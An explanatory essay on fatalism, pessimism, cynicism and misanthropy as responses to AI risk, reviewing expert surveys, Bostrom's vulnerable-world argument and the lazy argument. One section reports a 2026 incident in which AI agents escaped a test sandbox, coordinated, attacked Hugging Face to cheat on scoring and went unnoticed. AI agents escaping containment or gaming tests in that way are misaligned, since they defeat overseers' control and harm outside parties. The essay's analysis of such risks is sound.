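# Fatalism and misanthropy as responses to AI risk

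## What do pessimism, fatalism, cynicism and misanthropy about AI each claim?

Fatalism and misanthropy are two responses to AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes large-scale harm, from mass job loss to human extinction or permanent loss of control. A fatalist about AI believes that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. A misanthrope judges humankind as a whole to be morally bad, with or without hatred, and may see new reason for this judgment in how people are building AI. Both attitudes often accompany pessimism and cynicism. Pessimism about AI is the forecast that it will probably turn out badly for people, or at least has a serious chance of doing so. Cynicism is the belief that other people act mainly from self-interest and that it is unwise to trust them.

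Pessimism, fatalism, cynicism and misanthropy about AI are different kinds of claim, though they can seem to support one another when someone holds all four. Pessimism is a forecast that AI will ruin us, and events could prove it wrong. Fatalism says that nobody can stop it, which is a claim about what would happen if people acted differently. Cynicism is the psychological belief that everyone is in it for themselves. Misanthropy is the moral judgement that we deserve to be ruined, which no forecast could establish alone.

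### What people fear, and what governance would have to do

"Ruin" can mean many different harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts and published in February 2026, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Systemic risks are risks to jobs and human autonomy that could arise even if every system worked as its makers intended.

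The evidence behind these fears is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that a group of scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in April 2026 that AI was getting better at tasks such as designing pathogens, which lowers the expertise needed to misuse biology for weapons. The expert panel, however, found substantial uncertainty about how much such abilities raise the real-world danger, because producing a weapon still involves practical obstacles, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly reported that in February the panel thought AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that nobody had enough evidence to tell when or how they might. By September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic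 and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

People who fear extinction, the extreme case, mostly have in mind superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. No such system exists, but a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are trying to build one. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and China has its own frontier developers. Some of the alarm comes from inside these companies. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and he urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He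 added that a good future probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path".

AI governance means the laws, agreements, standards and company rules that steer how AI is built and used. What it would have to achieve depends on which risk people fear. A single country could do a good deal about job loss with taxes, retraining and income support. To prevent misuse, developers would have to test models for dangerous abilities before release and keep those abilities from people who would abuse them, which is harder with open-weight models, since anyone can download and run them. Preventing loss of control would mean holding back a system that nobody knows how to control, even while a rival pressed on with a similar one. One hold-out could undo the restraint of all the others, so the rules would have to bind competing companies and states at once. Little of this exists so far. IISD's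 *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the panel's findings, describes a small number of jurisdictions that are starting to make some risk management practices legal requirements.

### Why a bleak forecast is not fatalism

A forecast gives one probability. Fatalism compares several. Suppose a woman puts the chance of disaster at 90 percent if companies carry on as they are, and at 5 percent if governments agree to halt the most dangerous work. Suppose she also thinks that such an agreement has only a 10 percent chance of happening. (The figures are invented.) Her overall forecast is

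0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815,

or about 82 percent. That is a very gloomy number, and she is still no fatalist, because on her own figures an agreement would cut the danger by 85 percentage points. To be a fatalist she would have to hold that

P(disaster | agreement) = P(disaster | no agreement),

where the upright bar means "given", and she would have to say the same of every other action open to people. The size of the two numbers has nothing to do with it. Someone who puts both at 90 percent is a gloomy fatalist, and someone who puts both at 2 percent is a cheerful one.

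Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known real people with an extreme forecast, make a conditional claim of this kind. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, every person on Earth will die. But they also write that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. They wrote the book to persuade people to do so, which a fatalist would see little reason to do.

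The opposite pairing is fatalism without pessimism, held by someone who expects utopia from AI and thinks that no law, blunder or protest could prevent it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) comes close to this view. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not keep from the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they hold that AI able to replace human labour entirely will come whether or not any particular firm builds it. They expect longer lives, material abundance and an age of invention, and write that "we should be glad."

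They are not quite pure fatalists, since they think people can still choose how fast automation happens. They believe the course of technology is settled, but not every detail of human welfare. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Keller, who is fairly sympathetic to determinism, replies in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay makes two separate claims, that technology determines how societies turn out and that the world after automation will be very good, but gives a sustained argument only for the first. That seems right, and it shows how easily a forecast can go unexamined when it accompanies a claim about inevitability. Our speaker also leaves a forecast unexamined, but a bad one. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the determinism itself, arguing that people can influence which technologies arrive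 before others.

The pessimist's forecast about AI has two parts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts the question of whether AI will transform society at all before the question of whether the transformation will help or harm. A person can therefore reject pessimism about AI either because he expects great changes and welcomes them or because he thinks the technology will disappoint everyone.

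According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, ordinary speakers use "fatalism" to mean resignation toward events they take to be inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that nobody has the power to do anything other than what they actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes another version, on which human choices have no influence on future events, and finds it barely coherent. Deciding to boil an egg, for example, influences what happens to the egg. Fatalism about AI avoids this objection because it concerns only one outcome. A fatalist about AI can accept that choices affect careers and elections, and deny only that they affect how AI turns out. This is coherent, and everybody already thinks the same way about the eventual death of the sun.

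"Nobody can stop it" is ambiguous in a second way, which I suspect gives the phrase most of its appeal. It can mean that no combination of human actions would stop AI, and only this claim is fatalism. It can also mean that some combination would, but that people will not carry it out. This is a forecast about human behaviour, and the woman with the 82 percent holds it, since she thinks an agreement would work but does not expect one. Or the speaker may mean only that he cannot stop it himself, which is almost certainly true but is very little evidence about what a government, or a few thousand engineers acting together, could do.

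### Why neither implies a low opinion of people

A fatalist need not think badly of anyone's motives. Every executive in the AI industry could be conscientious and sincerely afraid of the technology, and each could still reason that a less careful rival will build the dangerous system if she doesn't, so her company should build it first. An observer might conclude that the race would continue whatever anyone did. He may be wrong about that, but his conclusion is consistent with thinking that everyone in the race is decent.

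A cynic doesn't have to be a fatalist either. Someone who believes that companies care only about money has an obvious remedy in fines and liability, which make dangerous conduct expensive. These work on selfish people, perhaps better than appeals to conscience do. A cynic can even be optimistic about AI, if they think the profit motive will keep companies from selling products that kill their customers.

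Cynicism can make a forecast gloomier. The woman in the example may put the chance of an agreement at 10 percent because she thinks politicians and executives act in their own interest. But her 82 percent forecast also depends on the 90 percent chance of disaster if the work goes on, and she has to base that figure on arguments about what AI systems would do.

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, MIRI's members deny that "generic cynicism or pessimism" drives their fear of AI. They write that they are "more optimistic than many about human nature" and believe in humanity's goodness and potential to grow. They say they are keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering and various other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They think humanity is able to "hit the brakes"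 and, with much more time, might even build superintelligence safely.

A sceptic could reply that any campaigner would say as much, since insulting the public is a poor way to recruit it. But the combination is consistent whether or not they are sincere, and their argument largely supports what they say. They argue roughly that researchers are trying to make AIs far smarter than people and will probably succeed, that current methods give researchers very little control over what such AIs would pursue, and that most of the outcomes an AI might pursue are bad for humans. This argument doesn't assume that developers are greedy, and it would still apply to developers with entirely good motives if they used the same methods. The book's forecast does rest partly on the "institutional conduct" around AI today, so it involves some judgements about people, but these concern how certain organisations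 are behaving and fall well short of a theory of human nature.

A person can be cynical about people's motives without condemning humanity, as a misanthrope does. An economist, for example, may believe that nearly everyone acts from self-interest nearly all the time and think no worse of them for it. Misanthropy also occurs without cynicism, because people condemn humanity for faults other than selfishness, such as cruelty to animals, complacency and foolishness. Someone can hold these against humankind while trusting his neighbours and expecting strangers to mean well.

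Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines misanthropy as systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind "as it has come to be", and argues that it requires neither hatred nor violence. One of his examples is Confucius, who thought that the failings of his age ran all through its way of life, and responded by taking on pupils, seeking out rulers who might listen to his advice and trying to restore rituals and music. Kidd calls this the Activist stance, and also finds it among environmentalists who want to remake industrial civilisation. An equivalent in AI would be a campaigner who considers humanity vain and reckless, and therefore wants strict laws on what it may build. On Kidd's account, Confucius scaled back his ambitions late in life, partly because he came increasingly to believe that moral improvement was impossible, so his fatalism developed long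 after his misanthropy.

Our speaker also claims more than a misanthrope has to. "We deserve it" combines the judgment that people are bad with the claim that it would therefore be fitting for AI to ruin them. Someone can accept the judgment and still find the punishment monstrous, if only because it would fall on infants.

### Whether a belief is true, and what it does

People who argue about "doomers" tend to conflate the question of whether the evidence supports each of these beliefs with the question of what happens if many people come to hold it.

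Each belief requires different evidence. Arguments about how AI systems work bear on pessimism's forecast. Assessing fatalism requires evidence about alternatives, such as how earlier attempts to restrain a technology turned out. Testing cynicism requires evidence of how people behave when cooperating means giving something up. Misanthropy's moral verdict depends on a standard as well as facts, because two people who agree about everything humanity has done may still disagree about whether to condemn it. The effects of holding each belief are a separate factual question.

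The example of the woman with the 82 percent forecast shows that the quality of a forecast doesn't determine how the public reacts to it. Suppose her figures are reasonable and she publishes them. If her readers despair and stop pressing their governments, the chance of an agreement might fall from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 88 percent. If they are frightened into demanding action, the chance of an agreement might rise to 50 percent, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 48 percent. Her estimate was equally well founded in both cases, so the public's reaction is not evidence of whether she calculated it properly.

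Fatalism can contribute to a disaster and still be false. Suppose an agreement would have prevented the disaster, but nearly everyone who could have arranged one was a fatalist and did not try. The disaster would then happen, and the last fatalists would feel vindicated, although nobody had made the serious attempt that could have shown they were wrong.

The harm a belief does is not evidence that it is false, either. If contempt for humanity made people worse at governing AI, that would be a reason to worry about its spread, but it would not refute the misanthrope's claims about slaughterhouses and wars. A flattering view of human nature might help people cooperate and still be wrong. Whether anyone may adopt a belief because it does good is a separate ethical question, which neither the evidence for the belief nor its effects can answer.

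## How much pessimism about AI does the evidence support?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we have no data on how often the attempt ends in disaster. Anyone estimating the probability has to rely on arguments, the behaviour of today's AI systems, and experts' estimates.

### What AI researchers answer

The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They estimated the probability that future AI advances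 will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

The researchers' estimates vary widely around those figures. Half gave at least 10 percent, and about a quarter gave at least 25 percent. Another quarter gave 1 percent or less, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

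*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives that round's median answer to the same question as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers. The median doubled in the next round, while the mean rose by only about two points. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when opinion has shifted fairly little. Different people also answered each time.

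A median and a mean can lie this far apart because a few people give very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer as follows, in percent (the answers are invented):

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80.

The median is 5, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2. The three most pessimistic researchers account for 140 of that total. If the most pessimistic had said 20 instead of 80, the mean would drop to 10.2 and the median would not change. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the probability someone would reach by trusting all ten equally, including the two who see no risk and the one who expects disaster. A headline that quotes only one of these figures leaves out most of what the researchers said.

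The reliability of such answers is also doubtful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and that changes in wording can greatly change the results. For example, researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Since their answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, their estimates of the chance of extinction are probably not accurate to within a few percentage points.

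Selection can also push the numbers up. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a standing panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute at first reported one result as a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but corrected this after readers objected. A note to *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average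 expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would describe progress as rapid. An expert could predict that and still be nearly sure that those 23 percent would be wrong.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the second-best answer is "probably not", though the odds remain worrying. It treats the institute's polls as the best available attempt to answer the question.

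### Ten percent of what?

Estimates of 10 percent recur in this debate but refer to different events. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they could not control. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts also gave 10 percent in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but for an event that causes over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. This second estimate therefore includes events that kill no one, such as a sufficiently costly cyberattack.

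The AI Impacts question sets no deadline and counts permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Extinction is much harder to bring about than most other catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily cause it, because people live scattered across the planet and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others. Extinction would also require some means of killing the survivors.

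Estimates also rest on different assumptions about what people will do. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Like the 90 percent in the earlier example of the woman with the gloomy forecast, Williams's figure covers only the case in which nobody intervenes, so his overall forecast could be much lower.

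Irving's estimate comes from interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade itself says the twelve are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, and mostly people with something to say agreed to talk. Their views show that serious alarm exists inside the companies, but not how common it is.

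### Why people who know the field disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about a tenth of those emailed, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool, think catastrophic risks are overstated, and believe humans can simply switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other expect advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

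Most of Field's respondents knew little of the theory behind the second view. 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts more widely, but the correlation could equally arise because people who are already worried read more about AI risk than those who find it implausible. He also surveyed only around ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

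His results also show that sorting experts into doomers and sceptics is misleading. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible for someone who thinks a 3 percent risk of catastrophe deserves a lot of work and a 50 percent estimate is absurd.

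Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2026) uses language models to break down interviews with experts on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, then compares the optimists' chains with the pessimists'. On extinction, the two sides rarely disputed current facts. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, agree about the state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They differ over how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. The podcast's guests are not a random sample, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Still, if the two sides disagree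 mainly about machines that do not exist yet, that would explain why years of new AI systems have not brought them together.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

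Pessimists see this as confirming several of their predictions. The agents pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised, hundreds of them coordinated, and their makers failed to notice. The episode also weakens the argument that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, since they have to notice the misbehaviour first. A sceptic can answer that the agents were pursuing a better test score and showed no wider goal. On this reading, the episode shows careless security around powerful software, which companies know how to fix.

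How much the incident should change someone's forecast depends on how much likelier such an event is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that will turn out fine. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of catastrophe are the old odds multiplied by that ratio. If someone starts at 10 percent, her odds are 1 to 9. If she thinks the incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, her odds become 3 to 9, or 25 percent. If she thinks careless testing would produce such incidents almost equally often in both worlds, and puts the ratio at 1.1, she ends up at about 11 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same investigation and reach very different forecasts. The ratio does seem to be somewhat above 1, because a world in which agents could not yet coordinate an attack, or in which developers reliably caught them, would have been safer.

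The AI Impacts respondents answered long before these incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller poll taken afterwards, in early October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Nearly two thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 49 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29 percent expected it to be bad. Without a similar poll from before July, nobody can tell whether the incidents changed these researchers' minds.

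### Replacing work and replacing people

Many people first encounter AI risk as a threat to their jobs, and the direct evidence on this conflicts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, they found that employment in these occupations had fallen since late 2022 by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had made essentially no difference to earnings or hours in any of eleven occupations.

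Both results may be correct. A company that stops hiring juniors does not lower the pay of its current employees, so an effect could appear among young Americans but not in an average across Danish workers. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish data covered only the first two years of chatbots. The American decline may have other causes too, such as the slump in technology hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, although the economists tried to control for this by comparing workers within the same firms.

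*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three views of how AI will affect jobs: it will hollow them out, reshape them gradually, or create entirely new ones. Tawil adds that all three could happen at once, and that governments have reason to prepare without knowing which will dominate.

None of these outcomes is the end of humanity, though talk of AI "replacing" us can obscure the difference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a replacement doctrine from an extinction doctrine. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or even nearly all human work, but people go on living in a recognisable economy, if only as owners and consumers. The extinction doctrine predicts that a superintelligence will escape control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. To get from replacement to extinction, one must also assume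 that superintelligence is possible, that people will fail to control it, and that its goals will be incompatible with human life. Payroll data provides almost no evidence about these assumptions.

The fear of losing jobs and the fear of losing control overlap in one scenario. Some people expect institutions to gradually hand economic, political and social functions to AI systems until humans no longer decide anything important. Lost jobs would be an early stage of that process, but also of many harmless outcomes, so a shortage of junior programming jobs cannot show which is under way.

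### Bostrom's urn

Some pessimists base their case on technology in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most careful argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes largely to luck.

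Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which happen to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, materials that only states can readily produce. Before physicists worked this out, they could not have ruled out an easier way to build one. He imagines that a nuclear explosion had turned out to need only glass, metal and a source of electricity. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city, and governments could not have prevented this by banning a material as common as glass.

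Bostrom's argument has three premises. The first is that people will keep inventing and cannot uninvent what they find. The second is that at least one technology within reach is a "black ball", meaning one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The third is that the world is in what Bostrom calls a "semi-anarchic default condition": states have a limited ability to stop individuals from doing harm, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and among billions of people there are always some who would use a weapon of mass destruction. If all of this holds, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation at some point, unless the world leaves its semi-anarchic condition first. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

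The third premise is the most secure, since it largely describes the present. The first is plausible, although people have some choice about which technologies to pursue and in what order. The argument depends most on the second, which has the least support. We cannot tell from the balls drawn so far what remains in the urn, and thought experiments about nuclear weapons that are easy to make show only that a black ball is conceivable, not that one exists. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

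AI is hard to place in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis because it could either increase or reduce the danger. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. AI that speeds up research would also bring new technologies sooner, including any dangerous ones, but AI that helped governments watch for dangerous activity could protect people against them. The main objection to Bostrom's remedy is that policing strict enough to stop every potential mass murderer might itself be a disaster. The hypothesis doesn't support fatalism, because it holds that devastation is likely only if the world fails to improve its governance enough to prevent it.

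### Do failed apocalypses count against this one?

The opposite argument also treats AI as one case among many. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* observes that for about a century people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and that civilisation is still here. The public had no such fear during the Industrial Revolution, and hardly anyone else took notice when Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out. Popular dread began after the First World War, when writers across the West predicted that ever deadlier weapons would end civilisation. On this view, people should take the failure of these earlier predictions into account when they judge the ones about AI.

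Past failures are a fair reason for caution about any new prophecy, but the sample is small. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Counting the four fears above and the interwar one, n is 5 and the chance is 1/7, or about 14 percent, which happens to lie between the AI researchers' median and mean estimates. It would be silly to take this figure seriously. The rule assumes total ignorance at the start, which favors the prophecy, and the prophecies about nuclear war and global warming could still come true. But five failures are too few to show that a sixth prophecy is safe to ignore.

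Some prophecies also fail because people believe them. In the 1970s scientists warned that certain chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase those chemicals out, and the layer is now recovering. The warning should not count as a false alarm, because the harm was limited by acting on it. But this explanation for a failed prophecy holds only where there is evidence that the response made the difference. Between the world wars, fear of modern weapons helped to bring about the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships. War still came in 1939, with worse weapons than before, and civilisation survived it. The prophets had correctly predicted the bombing of cities but were wrong about its consequences, and the treaty was not the reason.

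There is another problem with counting past predictions of disaster. If a technology had already killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so observers will always find that no prediction of extinction has come true. This is less of a problem for smaller disasters, because survivors would know if new technologies regularly destroyed half of civilisation.

AI may not belong with the earlier cases, because a sufficiently capable AI agent might look for ways around the people who guard it, which a bomb does not do. But believers in earlier apocalypses also had reasons why theirs was different. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the general trend. It seems right to use the track record to lower a starting estimate of the risk, but it cannot replace an examination of what AI systems are likely to do.

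### Is the extinction story the industry's own?

Some critics think that arguing over probabilities already concedes too much. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued in October 2026 that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. For years, he writes, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. Saying that those inventions might destroy the world flatters the inventors, and presenting technical progress as a law of nature protects them from interference. When Coxon and Hubinger spoke up, journalists assumed that the people who build AI must know best and asked little about where the claims had come from. Ball thinks the right response is to challenge this framing rather than argue over the numbers.

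Part of this is convincing. Being good at training language models doesn't make someone good at forecasting whether humanity will survive, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement that much of the press treated as a measurement. Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is framed, and hearing only about extinction gives a poor idea of what worries them. Portfolio notes that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83 percent saw substantial or extreme reason for concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

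However, Ball's explanation of where the fear comes from does not fit some of his own examples. He traces the warnings to Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, a philosopher and a physicist who did not need an AI company to recruit them, and to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the industry's central project stopped. The AI Impacts figures don't come mainly from the industry's leaders either. AI Impacts believes its sample contains too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less, and the respondents still gave a median of 10 percent. Ball could answer that academics have absorbed the same story. That is possible, but it would make his claim very hard to test.

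The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies, some of which have delayed or paused work in response to safety concerns, but their employees are still not neutral witnesses. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the twelve people in the Palisade interviews, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. A speaker's motives are a good reason to give less weight to her unsupported claims, but they do not weaken her arguments, which people outside the industry can examine for themselves.

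### What the numbers justify

Only a minority of AI researchers think that AI will probably lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, since about three quarters of the AI Impacts respondents put the risk below 25 percent. Many more think there is a serious chance of it. In the 2023 survey, 59 percent of those who were pessimistic on balance still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

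The evidence falls far short of justifying certainty of doom. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has roughly three steps: researchers will succeed, they will lack control of what they build, and disaster will follow. Someone who gave each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of disaster at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. That is a dreadful number, but it leaves a better than one in four chance that the disaster doesn't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that some of the steps deserve far more than 90 percent. But to reach 99 percent overall, every step would have to be nearly certain, and the disputes over control and recovery show that experts are far from that certain.

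The low estimates are not very reassuring either. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to around 80 million expected deaths, and governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller disasters. Someone who answers "1 percent" may mean only that he can't rule it out, and might have said one in ten thousand if the researchers had pressed him. But a low forecast can also depend on precautions that nobody has taken yet. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that some forecasters may be calm because they expect governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, their optimism is a poor argument against regulating it.

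## Is a bad outcome inevitable, and is acting against it pointless?

One ancient argument that effort is useless does not depend on any facts about the danger. In *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero applies it to a sick man who wonders whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether he calls one or not, and if he is fated not to recover, no doctor can help him. One or the other must be fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Philosophers call this the idle argument or the lazy argument, and Cicero observes that anyone who followed it would do nothing all their life.

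Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher who believed that everything happens by fate, rejected the argument. He allowed that some events, such as Socrates dying on a particular day, might be fated whatever anyone does. But it cannot be fated that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not Laius sleeps with his wife, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning fated only together with the actions that bring them about. The sick man may recover because he calls the doctor, in which case both the call and the recovery were fated.

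The AI version of the argument wrongly assumes that the outcome will be the same whether or not people act. It runs as follows. Either AI will destroy us or it won't. If it will, laws won't save us, and if it won't, we don't need them, so there is no point in passing any. Chrysippus would reply that if humanity survives, it may survive because of those laws. It is trivially true that if disaster is coming, it is coming. But fatalism depends on the further claim that disaster would have come even if people had acted differently, and that doesn't follow. The same reasoning would make it pointless for AI companies to work on superintelligence, since it will either arrive or not arrive regardless of their work, but no company appears to have drawn this conclusion.

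Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, objected to Chrysippus that if earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether the sick man calls the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the lazy argument as a real problem for the Stoics. Applied to AI, Carneades's worry would be that good laws might work, but that money and rivalry have already settled whether governments will pass them. This could be true, but it gives nobody a reason to be idle, because people, like the sick man, don't know what they are fated to do until they decide.

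### What an action is worth

Decision theory replaces fate with probabilities. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes a certain action, and p₁ the probability if someone does. Let L be the size of the loss, and c the cost of the action in the same units. The expected value of acting is then

(p₀ − p₁) × L − c.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and an action would lower the risk from 90 percent to 89.9 percent. Before costs, the expected benefit is 0.001 × 8 billion, or eight million lives. Lowering the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would have the same expected benefit. For a given loss, the benefit depends only on how much the action lowers the risk, so a high risk does not by itself support fatalism.

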